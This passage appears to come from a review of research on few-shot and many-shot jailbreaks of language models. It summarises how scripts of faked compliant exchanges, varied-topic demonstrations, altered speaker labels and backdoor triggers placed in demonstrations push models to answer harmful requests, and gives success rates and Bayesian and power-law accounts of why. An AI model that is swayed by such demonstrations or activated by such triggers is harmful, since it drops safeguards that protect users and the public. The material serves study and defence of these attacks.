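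These rates rise with the number of demonstrations, as they do in the In-Context Attack, but probably for a different reason. Eight examples give the search program far more text to edit than one does, so it has more chances to find a damaging edit. The In-Context Attack involves no search, and each extra demonstration only repeats the pattern.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes tests with counterfactual demonstrations. These are almost identical to the text that the model has to classify, but a small difference changes the label. If the target is "I expected to hate the ending, and I loved it", the demonstration might be "I expected to love the ending, and I hated it", correctly labeled "negative". The risk is that the model copies that label to the target.

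In *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated one version of this test on open models, using 16 ordinary demonstrations followed by one counterfactual. The models gave wrong answers 40% of the time on average. That figure includes any mistakes they would have made without the counterfactual, so the counterfactual's own effect must be smaller.

Attackers can also cause errors with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied backdoors that an attacker plants in a model's weights and that still work when a user sets the task through demonstrations. The user's demonstrations can be innocent because the danger comes from whoever trained the model, and nearly all users rely on models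 trained by others.

Later attacks moved the trigger into the prompt. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces an attack that hides triggers in the demonstrations, partly because planting a backdoor by fine-tuning a large model is expensive. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another, BadChain, which uses worked examples with an extra, faulty reasoning step. When the trigger phrase appears in a new question, the model repeats the faulty step and gets the answer wrong.

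### Examples of bad behaviour

Anil and colleagues used three kinds of demonstration that go against safety training. They tested all three on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, so the three can be compared.

The first set, like the In-Context Attack, paired forbidden requests with compliant answers. It had about 10,000 questions in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second set paired 568 innocent questions, for example about Cantonese opera, with insulting replies. With the film assistant, a user might ask when a film came out and be insulted for their taste. The third set took yes-or-no personality items from an existing collection and answered them as a psychopath, a narcissist or another unpleasant character would.

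Insults took the fewest demonstrations to elicit from Claude 2.0. After about eight, it insulted the user more than half the time, and after 256, more than 90% of the time. Eight demonstrations of compliance led it to give harmful answers to only about 1% of requests in the worst of the four categories. On the personality items, it gave the malign answer almost every time after more than 128 demonstrations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B did the same on the psychopathy items, the only ones that Anil and colleagues tried on every model.

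The gap between insults and compliance is surprisingly large. A likely reason is that developers train models thoroughly to refuse harmful requests, and a question about opera doesn't resemble one. Insults are also much alike, so a few of them establish the pattern, while useful answers vary a lot from one crime to another. Part of the gap may also come from lenient judging, since an answer counted as insulting if a judge model found any rude, mean or irreverent passage in it.

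The personality items are the weakest evidence of the three. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would match the psychopath's answers about half the time. Agreeing with an unpleasant statement also does no direct harm, and a model that agrees may still refuse to help with a crime.

### One demonstration and a lot of instructions

Mo and colleagues covered more kinds of bad behaviour than any of the studies above. They tested eight "aspects of trustworthiness" on 19 versions of open models from five families. Each prompt contained a single malicious demonstration, in which one speaker makes a request and a second, the "target", complies.

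| Aspect | What the target does in the demonstration | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Completes a hateful sentence | 0.64 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 |
| Stereotypes | Agrees with a racist opinion | 99.9% |
| Ethics | Calls an armed robbery "not wrong" | 96.2% |
| Fairness | Predicts a low income because the person is a woman | 59.7% |
| Privacy | Reads out a phone number that appears in the prompt | 99.8% |
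| Hallucination | Picks an invented answer over the correct one | 51.3% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446 | 99.9% |
| Robustness | Gives the label that fits a near-identical text | 96.8% |

The first three rows mostly concern things that safety training discourages, and the last three concern accuracy. The privacy test is hard to classify because the phone number was in the prompt, where any competent model could find it.

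These high rates were probably due mostly to the instructions in the prompt. With one demonstration, the In-Context Attack had no success against GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b on AdvBench. The prompt used by Mo and colleagues included a demonstration, but it also told the model outright how to behave and made it continue a reply that already began with an "internal thought". For stereotypes, the prompt ordered the model to open with words of agreement, and Mo and colleagues then counted agreement as success. Without a test that kept the instructions and dropped the demonstration, there is no way to know how much the demonstration added.

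Comparing versions of the same model is more useful. In the Falcon and Mistral families, the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions were easier to attack than the base models. The MPT and Llama 2 chat versions, which were also trained to be harmless, were harder to attack than their base models. So safety training helped against these prompts, at least on average, but it's less clear that it helped against the examples in them rather than just the instructions.

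Mo and colleagues used *DecodingTrust*'s most effective prompts as a baseline. Across the six aspects that both studies covered, those prompts averaged 56% on the same open models, while Mo and colleagues' own prompts averaged 86%. *DecodingTrust*'s prompts for toxicity and stereotypes relied on instructions, although the paper is sometimes listed among work on malicious demonstrations. It did use demonstrations for privacy, where some examples protected personal details and others revealed them, and for fairness, where the examples treated men and women unequally.

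### Does the topic have to match?

The demonstrations in the In-Context Attack don't have to match the topic of the target request. Zeming Wei and colleagues chose the demonstration requests at random from AdvBench, so the examples covered a mixture of subjects.

Anil and colleagues tested whether the topic of the demonstrations matters, using Claude 2.0 and only target requests from the "deception" category. The attack failed when every demonstration came from "discrimination". When the demonstrations came from all the categories except deception, it worked as well as when they came from deception itself. The researchers concluded that variety matters more than a match in topic, and suggested that a long and varied enough set of demonstrations might work as a "universal" jailbreak.

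This makes sense if the model is in effect inferring what sort of assistant the script describes. An assistant that writes one prejudiced essay after another may just be prejudiced, but if it also explains how to buy illegal goods and writes threats, the simplest explanation is that it answers any request.

The demonstrations' similarity to the target, rather than their variety, could also explain the result. In the sample questions that Anil and colleagues print, the discrimination question is a request for an argument, and the answer is paragraphs of opinion. The deception and illegal goods questions are requests for instructions, and the answers are numbered steps. The varied set therefore included answers of the same type as the target, while the discrimination set may have had few or none. A test with only demonstrations about illegal goods would help to separate the two explanations.

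Deception also seems to have been a favourable case. Anil and colleagues repeated the varied version of the test with each category in turn as the target. In most categories, the attack was less effective when they left out that category's own demonstrations, but it still improved steadily as they added more demonstrations. A separate group within the team, using its own code, also found that varied demonstrations help on HarmBench.

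A broader worry is that examples of one narrow kind of misconduct could make a model misbehave in general. The discrimination examples didn't do this, but that result comes from one pair of topics on one model, so it would be rash to rely on it.

### Do the examples have to be harmful?

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found no consistent advantage for varied topics and questioned whether the content of the examples matters at all. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The targets were 50 clearly harmful requests, chosen after discarding any that models answered without an attack. They ran each test five times, each time with the examples in a different order, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

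Demonstrations about crime, privacy, discrimination and three other subjects produced similar results, and mixing the subjects did no better overall. Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why the two groups' findings disagree. If models were already trained on the public examples, only unfamiliar ones may have much effect.

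Kim and colleagues also found that harmless questions with harmless answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Repeating a single harmless exchange hundreds of times also worked, as did filling the prompt with meaningless text. They concluded that context length matters most, and that these attacks don't specifically teach a model to be harmful.

That would undermine the usual account of few-shot jailbreaks if it were true in general, but the prompts in these tests also opened with an instruction that assigned the model a "secret role", which was itself a jailbreak attempt. With an ordinary, safe instruction in its place, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may have made the role instruction more effective rather than persuading the models by example.

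Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, so a run of harmful exchanges may have made the model more likely to refuse. A test of the 8-billion-parameter model supports this. In the base version, harmful examples raised the success rate, while harmless ones had little effect. After instruction tuning, harmful examples became less effective and harmless ones more effective.

Length alone also doesn't easily explain Anil and colleagues' results. The discrimination prompts were long and full of harmful answers but still failed on deception requests, so the content of the examples made a difference, at least for Claude 2.0.

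The In-Context Attack raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 1% to 46%. The length of the prompt probably explains very little of that increase, but the published rates for harmful demonstrations aren't enough to confirm this. A control with ten harmless exchanges of the same length would show how much length contributed.

Kim and colleagues found that, with the role instruction in place, the success rate often peaked between 512 and 1,024 tokens, fell as they added more examples, and rose again near the maximum length. Their standard set of 512 examples filled the whole 128,000 tokens, so the first peak would correspond to between two and four demonstrations. Zeming Wei and colleagues found that the success rate only rose as they went from one demonstration to twenty, but they used no such instruction.

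### Changing the speaker labels

Safety training uses conversations in a fixed format, so a script in an unfamiliar format might confuse the model and spoil the attack. Anil and colleagues tried three changes to the insult examples: swapping the user and assistant labels, translating the labels into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer".

The measure was negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability. As demonstrations are added to the prompt, NLL falls from a starting level given by the intercept at a speed given by the exponent. The new labels changed the intercept substantially but left the exponent nearly unchanged, so the model learned from each further example about as quickly as before.

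The shift in the intercept seemed to help the attacker. Anil and colleagues suggest that safety training carried over less well to the unusual formats because they were further from the conversations used in that training.

Anil and colleagues also looked inside a model to see how it handled odd labels. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated the average difference between the numbers for the user's label and those for the assistant's across 1,000 ordinary conversations. They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and checked how closely the new labels matched that difference. The match improved over the first few exchanges, so the model was apparently learning from the conversation which label stood for the user and which for the assistant.

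The exact labels matter less than one might expect, because the model can learn a new convention from the same examples that demonstrate the bad behaviour. Dropping the dialogue format altogether has a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues used continuous prose instead of questions and answers, the first peak in the success rate typically moved from around 1,000 tokens or fewer to between 4,000 and 16,000.

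### Who wrote the answers?

An attacker can write the harmful example answers by hand, as Mo and colleagues did, but that becomes tedious after about a dozen. Zeming Wei and colleagues instead got theirs from a weaker model, using the suffix search from the AdvBench study to make Vicuna-7b answer 20 harmful requests. They then put the results into prompts for other models, including GPT-4.

The example answers came from Vicuna-7b, a small model with limited knowledge, and GPT-4 could surely have written better ones. They still got GPT-4 to comply with most requests. The demonstrations seem to work by showing the assistant answering, and the quality of the answers may not matter much. When Zeming Wei and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7b itself, the examples were in its own words, which may have made them easier for it to continue. That could account for part of the attack's 87% success rate with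 ten demonstrations, although Vicuna-7b is also weakly defended.

Anil and colleagues needed far more examples and generated them with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Anthropic does not offer that model to the public, but they note that openly available models without harmlessness training could generate such examples too, so the lack of access isn't much of an obstacle.

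The results on topic show that an attacker can demonstrate compliance on subjects they know about, and the model will supply the answer they lack from what it learned in training. A user who wants to know how *The Glass Harbour* ends, for example, only has to know how some other films end. Writing the demonstrations would be a bigger obstacle if they had to contain the information the attacker wanted, because someone who needed detailed instructions for making a biological weapon couldn't write them.

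## Why would a few examples outweigh safety training?

Safety training can involve many thousands of examples, yet ten invented exchanges in a prompt could override it. One explanation is that safety training makes harmful answers extremely improbable but not impossible, and each demonstration then multiplies their odds, so a few demonstrations can be enough to make a harmful answer likely. Zeming Wei and colleagues formalized this idea in a simple mathematical theory, with a theorem about how many demonstrations are enough.

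### A mixture of two assistants

The theory describes a language model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text. P_H produces harmful answers and P_S produces safe ones. The probability of any text *s* is

P(*s*) = λP_H(*s*) + (1 − λ)P_S(*s*)

where λ is the weight of the harmful distribution. In the film example, P_S is an assistant that keeps endings secret and P_H is one that gives them away. If λ is one in a million, a user who simply asks how *The Glass Harbour* ends will find out about once in every million attempts.

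In this theory, safety training makes λ small, but Zeming Wei and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect λ to be exactly zero, because natural language is complex and the training text contains toxic material.

This description only requires the weights of the two distributions to change with the prompt, so it can be useful even if the network doesn't contain two separate assistants. Five exchanges that give away endings are much more likely to come from the indiscreet assistant than from the discreet one, so the next answer is more likely to come from the indiscreet one.

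Three assumptions make the effect easy to calculate:

- Requests carry no information. Both distributions give each request the same probability, so only the answers count as evidence.
- Within each distribution, earlier exchanges don't affect the next answer. The discreet assistant is just as discreet after nine spoilers as it was before them.
- The two distributions are clearly different. For any harmful request, the answer that P_H favours is more than e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S, where Δ is a fixed positive number. The same holds in reverse for the answer that P_S favours.

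### How many demonstrations are enough?

Before any demonstrations, the odds of the harmful distribution are λ/(1 − λ). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence, multiplies these odds by the ratio of the prompt's probability under P_H to its probability under P_S. The requests cancel out of this ratio because of the first assumption. The second assumption allows a separate calculation for each answer, and the third guarantees that each answer contributes a factor of at least e^Δ. After *k* demonstrations, the odds are therefore at least

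λ/(1 − λ) × e^(kΔ)

Zeming Wei and colleagues express the result in terms of risk, the expected harmfulness of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. According to their theorem, the risk comes within ε of that of the purely harmful distribution if

*k* ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Suppose Δ is 2, so that each answer is about 7.4 times as probable under P_H, and ε is 0.1. If λ is 10⁻⁶, the three logarithms add up to 16.8, and half of that is 8.4, so nine demonstrations are enough. If λ is 10⁻¹², the result is 15.3, so sixteen are enough. The attacker can offset safety training that makes the harmful distribution a million times less likely with only seven more examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm of λ.

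The table shows how the weights change when λ is 10⁻⁶ and each demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly e².

| Demonstrations | Odds of the harmful distribution | Probability of the harmful distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 2% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 9 | 66 | 98.5% |

The first five demonstrations multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about 22,000, but the probability is still only 2%, so someone who only counted harmful answers would hardly notice. The next four raise it to 98.5%. This jump resembles the one in the attack's success rate on GPT-4 between five and ten demonstrations. It would also occur if the software chose tokens in proportion to their probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one.

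The second half of the theorem covers safe demonstrations, with ln(1/(1 − λ)) in place of ln(1/λ). That term is almost zero when λ is tiny, so two safe demonstrations are enough with the same Δ and ε. Zeming Wei and colleagues note that this agrees with their experiments, in which the defence used only one or two examples.

However, this half of the theorem describes a prompt with no harmful demonstrations. A model with a λ of 10⁻⁶ is already safe on such a prompt, even without safe demonstrations. If an attacker adds harmful demonstrations and every answer is equally strong evidence, each safe demonstration cancels one harmful one. Two safe demonstrations and nine harmful ones would then give odds of 1.2, the same as seven harmful ones alone.

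### Where the theory is too simple

Zeming Wei and colleagues did not estimate λ or Δ for any real model. With both left free, the formula can fit almost any single count of demonstrations. The theorem also gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient but may be more than an attack needs, so it can't explain why an attack fails with five.

Their success rates for GPT-4 on AdvBench allow a rough test of whether every demonstration multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The rates were 1%, 46%, 79% and 81% with five, ten, fifteen and twenty demonstrations. If the factor were the same for every demonstration, each additional five would also multiply the odds by a constant factor. Instead, the odds rise about 84-fold between five and ten demonstrations, 4.4-fold between ten and fifteen, and only 1.1-fold between fifteen and twenty.

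A single λ and a constant Δ clearly don't describe the overall rates, but this doesn't quite refute the theory. The 1% figure is imprecise, and each rate combines many requests, some of which the model may resist much more strongly than others. Answers from a fully harmful assistant might also sometimes count as failures.

A Δ as low as 2 is also hard to explain. The safe film assistant would almost never begin its reply with the murderer's name. If that reply had a probability of one in ten thousand under P_S and close to one under P_H, Δ would be about 9, and two demonstrations would overcome a λ of 10⁻⁶. Yet on AdvBench, one demonstration had no effect on GPT-4, and five had very little. Either λ is far smaller than 10⁻⁶, or the model gives each example much less weight than Bayes' rule would.

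Assuming only two distributions causes a different problem. If all harmful answers came from one distribution, the discriminatory examples that Anil and colleagues tried on Claude 2.0 should have worked on deception requests too, but they didn't. A separate distribution for an assistant that is only prejudiced could explain this. The theorem doesn't cover narrow sets like the discriminatory essays, because it draws its demonstrations from the same range of harmful requests as the target.

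The second assumption rules out learning within each distribution. It implies that ten copies of the same exchange are as persuasive as ten different exchanges, although a sensible reader would learn little from the copies. But real models do pick up format and tone from earlier turns. The first assumption is also doubtful, because a long run of suspicious requests could make a safe assistant more cautious.

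### Working out what kind of text it is

The mixture is a special case of a broader account that treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to propose this interpretation, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

Xie and colleagues start from the idea that documents are consistent. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what sort of document it is processing, a hidden property they call a concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the model infers that the concept concerns nationalities and continues with "Polish".

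Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the prompt is improbable text. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still find the right concept if each example gives more evidence for it than the odd format takes away. For each alternative concept, the average evidence favoring the right one, summed over the tokens of an example, must exceed two error terms, one for the example's unnatural start and one for its separator. The model's predictions then approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows.

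The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state determines the next token. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this type. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy improved with more or longer examples. This ability depended on the training text having hidden concepts.

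This helps explain why a jailbreak script doesn't have to look like a realistic conversation. A chat in which someone asks for the endings of five unrelated films and then a sixth is unusual, but the answers still give strong evidence about the assistant. Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't include safety training, so treating that training as a change in the initial probability of a concept goes beyond their theory.

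A well-known finding seems to conflict with this account. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that it often matters little whether the labels in demonstrations are correct. If a model infers its task from pairs of questions and answers, wrong answers should mislead it. Xie and colleagues' theory partly explains the finding, because the questions also help to identify the concept. For example, a list of film reviews suggests a task about film reviews even if half the labels are wrong.

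The finding suggests that the example answers in a jailbreak don't have to be true. A user could invent the endings of five real films, and the film assistant might still infer that it should reveal the ending of the sixth. The weak model's answers that Zeming Wei and colleagues used against GPT-4 fit this idea. But the answers still matter, because replacing them with refusals turns the attack into the defence, even when the requests stay the same.

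### Can a prompt bring back any behaviour?

Zeming Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns short prompts. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar mixture to study what prompts of any length can do. They score sentences from −1 to +1 on a behaviour such as politeness and split the model into a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Their main theorem is that if the badly behaved part has any weight, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as that part.

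The result is often summarised as showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour the model retains, but it holds only if the badly behaved part has a negative average score and remains distinguishable from the rest. Remaining distinguishable means that, however long the text already is, the next sentence from the bad part adds on average at least a minimum amount of evidence about which part produced it. If sentences stopped adding evidence after the first few, a longer prompt would not help.

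These conditions require more than nonzero weight. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so a trace of any behaviour is easy to find, but it is harder to show that the trace belongs to a coherent pattern the model can follow for many sentences. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the required prompt fits in a real context window. Under stronger conditions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective instruction at the start of the prompt, and to attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

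The researchers tested parts of the theory on Meta's LLaMA models. As the prompt grew longer, a model's predictions became more like those of a badly behaved version of that model. They also found preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good behaviour.

That could matter a lot for few-shot attacks. In Zeming Wei and colleagues' formula, training that reduced λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² but also raised Δ from 2 to 4 would lower the number of demonstrations sufficient for an attack from nine to eight. The model would be a million times safer on bare requests but slightly easier to attack with examples. Wolf and colleagues left this possibility for later work, so it is only a hypothesis.

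### Do later examples count for less?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested whether a Bayesian formula can describe how real models respond to more examples. With two tasks, the predicted probability of the next correct answer after *n* examples is

[ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the initial weights of the demonstrated task and the alternative, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each gives to an example, and *K* measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The formula is close to Zeming Wei and colleagues' theory, with ρ⁺ corresponding to λ. Each example multiplies the odds by (P⁺/P⁻)^K, which corresponds to e^Δ. Researchers can estimate the values in this formula from measurements, unlike those in the theorem.

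Arora and colleagues fitted it to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, using reasoning tests, items on unpleasant personality traits and harmful requests from HarmBench. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the initial weight of the unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought them back. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the initial weight of each task and leaves what the model has learned about the tasks in place.

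Their experiments on small artificial models suggest this depends on the amount and type of fine-tuning. A little supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the initial weights, but more of it also damaged the models' knowledge of the tasks they were being trained away from. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, affected that knowledge more widely and even made the models worse at the task they were supposed to prefer.

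Other formulas fit about as well as the Bayesian one, so its good fit doesn't prove that models reason in a Bayesian way. Across the real models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did predict best on artificial data when the researchers fitted it to only the first 5% of each curve. Arora and colleagues say only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with the behaviour.

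There is also direct evidence against that interpretation. *AutoElicit* (2024) recounts a 2024 finding that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, if such a learner generates further examples from its own predictions, those predictions should not drift in any direction on average. Models may therefore only approximate Bayesian inference, and the approximation could get worse in long prompts.

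The power law is also hard to reconcile with the mixture theory, in which each additional demonstration has the same effect on the odds. In Anil and colleagues' measurements, each doubling of the number of demonstrations has about the same proportional effect on NLL, so the tenth demonstration has much less effect than the second.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They keep the Bayesian odds but discount the evidence as it accumulates. Without any other intervention, the logarithm of the odds after *N* demonstrations is

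*b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *b* reflects the model's initial inclination, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the original theory. If α is between zero and one, the log odds still rise without limit, but more and more slowly.

Suppose α is 0.5, λ is 10⁻⁶, and γ is large enough for the harmful distribution to overtake the safe one after about seven demonstrations. The probability of the harmful distribution then rises from 11% with five demonstrations to 88% with nine, so the switch is still fairly sudden. But reducing λ to 10⁻¹² would raise the number of demonstrations needed to about 28, compared with 14 if every example counted equally. Discounting therefore makes stronger safety training more valuable than the original theorem suggests, though the attack is still possible.

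Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 demonstrations of five personas, including a psychopathic one, answering yes-or-no questions. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data not used to fit it. The formula also worked well when the examples systematically mislabeled the sentiment of sentences about finance. The model learned the wrong labels, so models don't simply ignore labels, even if correct ones may often matter little.

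The two findings don't fit together exactly. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, NLL falls faster than any power law once the harmful distribution dominates. Anil and colleagues' measurements average over many target requests, which may also hide the difference. If some requests succeed after five examples and others only after fifty, the average NLL will fall gradually even if each request switches suddenly. Yes-or-no questions are also a much simpler test than requests for long, harmful answers.

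### What happens inside the model?

These formulas describe behaviour that very different mechanisms could produce. Studies of prompts with around ten examples have found that a model can compress what the examples have in common into a task vector, a list of numbers that it then applies to the final question. Anil and colleagues used this idea in a simplified mathematical description of many-shot learning.

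In the earlier example of French word pairs, the network first gathers the information about each pair at its last token, such as "apple". An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then averages this information across all the pairs. The rest of the network uses that average to translate the last French word. A simpler case is an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever came after it.

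An average becomes more reliable as the number of examples, *n*, grows, but each new example changes it less. Anil and colleagues showed that the gap between the expected success rate and its limit would be proportional to 1/*n*, which is a power law. Attention to the special token at the start of the text can have a similar effect, because it contributes a fixed amount to the average that further examples gradually dilute. Either process would give later examples less influence, as Bigelow and colleagues' discount does.

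This is a plausible explanation of diminishing returns, but Anil and colleagues did not test it on a real network. The explanation also normally gives an exponent of 1 regardless of model size, whereas they measured larger exponents in larger models.

Bigelow and colleagues provide more direct evidence from activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network. They calculated the average difference in these numbers between two contrasting sets of prompts, then added a multiple of it while the model processed the examples. The model needed fewer demonstrations to adopt a persona when steered towards it and more when steered away. The effect matched a change in *b*, the initial inclination, and the formula predicted the switching points with a correlation of 0.97.

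So the theory's initial inclination seems to correspond to something researchers can adjust inside the network. But the adjustment generally worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The main experiments also used models with no more than 9 billion weights.

Other research has looked for the source of refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal numbers. Machine-optimised suffixes suppress that direction, according to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026). Later work found several independent refusal directions, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that it can still refuse when some of them are suppressed. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) finds that strengthening or weakening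 particular attention heads can shift a model from refusing a request to continuing the text.

This last result resembles the conflict in a few-shot jailbreak, but it doesn't show that demonstrations act on the same heads. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* also describes research that separates a model's internal judgement that a request is harmful from its tendency to refuse. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal while leaving the judgement intact. Few-shot jailbreaks may well do the same, since they don't disguise the target request. Measuring both signals as the number of demonstrations increases would be a good way to test this.

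## What changed when a handful of examples became hundreds?

A many-shot jailbreak uses the same kind of script as a few-shot one, but the script is much longer. Anil and colleagues' main change was to study the number of demonstrations itself. They raised it from one to 256 and measured how much more effective the attack became.

Prompts could hold hundreds of examples because context windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts for harmful requests held 205 demonstrations in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. At that size, a 4,000-token window fits at most eleven demonstrations, and a 10-million-token window fits almost 30,000.

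Developers had lengthened context windows so that people could give a model a whole book or codebase. Anil and colleagues write that this seemingly innocuous update opened a way to attack the models. Anthropic told other developers about the problem before publishing the research.

### From five demonstrations to 256

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 "doesn't work at all with 5 shots" but works consistently with 256. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered in each of four categories.

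| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

An attack limited to the eleven demonstrations that fit in 4,000 tokens would almost always have failed against Claude 2.0. Success rates became substantial only somewhere between 16 and 64 demonstrations, and they were still rising at 205.

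The rise is probably real. The researchers used the same target requests at every length, so the longer prompts did not get easier questions. Claude 2.0 itself judged the answers, using a prompt with about a dozen labelled examples. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 human-labelled answers. A 2% error rate is too high to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from zero, but it can't explain a rate of 73%.

The summary slightly oversimplifies the results for both small and large numbers of demonstrations. Five demonstrations may fail to get help with a crime, but about eight were usually enough to get insults. The tests on harmful requests stopped at 205 demonstrations, when the model still refused most requests about violence and hate, so "consistently" better describes the results for insults.

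Around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models on the personality items. But the evidence is weakest for Llama 2 70B, because its context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many demonstrations could fit.

With 128 demonstrations, the attack also succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of 200 requests from HarmBench. In the HarmBench paper, the best attack on the same model succeeded 2% of the time.

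### A formula for the number of demonstrations

Success rates reveal little while they are close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the NLL of harmful answers, which can fall a long way before the model gives one. They found that it followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after *n* demonstrations. E means an average over many target requests and sets of demonstrations, so the left-hand side is the average NLL. C is the intercept and α is the exponent. The average NLL never falls below K, however many demonstrations the attacker adds. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

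If K is 0, C is 10 and α is 0.5, the NLL is 10 divided by the square root of *n*, so bringing it down to 1 takes 100 demonstrations. If safety training doubles C to 20, the number rises to 400. If training instead halves α to 0.25, the number rises to 10,000. A defender would much rather lower the exponent than raise the intercept, because a higher intercept only multiplies the number of demonstrations by a fixed factor for a given α.

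The floor, K, also affects how many demonstrations the attacker needs. With the original values of C and α, setting K to 0.5 raises the number from 100 to 400, and no number is enough when K is 1.

The next table uses the original values and assumes a one-word harmful answer, such as the film assistant might give if asked for the murderer's name.

| Demonstrations | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
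|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.6 | 54% |

In this example, five demonstrations make the answer about 250 times more likely, but a tester who tried the prompt 50 times could easily never see it. The many-shot study therefore makes the earlier few-shot results easier to interpret, because a five-shot attack that failed may still have made the answer more likely, and more demonstrations could raise its probability further.

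The simple formula is least reliable for short prompts, however. It has no value at all for a prompt without demonstrations, because the NLL becomes infinite as *n* approaches zero. Anil and colleagues also tried a modified version:

NLL = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

In the modified power law, the curve starts at a finite value, stays fairly flat while *n* is much smaller than the constant n_c, and then falls like an ordinary power law. This version fitted the psychopathy items well even with few demonstrations, though the researchers concede that the good fit may be due partly to the extra constant. If the modified version is right, the first few demonstrations have less effect than the later part of the curve would suggest.

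### NLL is not a success rate

If the film assistant's software always picks the likelier of two words, the murderer's name or the start of a refusal, the success rate calculated from the table rises from 0% with 208 demonstrations to 100% with 209, although the NLL barely changes.

Longer answers weaken the connection further. The NLL of an answer is the sum over all its tokens, and it covers only one exact text chosen in advance. For the harmful requests, it was still in the hundreds with 64 demonstrations, so the model had practically no chance of producing that text word for word. The model nevertheless gave some harmful answer to between 14% and 37% of the requests, because there are a great many other ways to write one.

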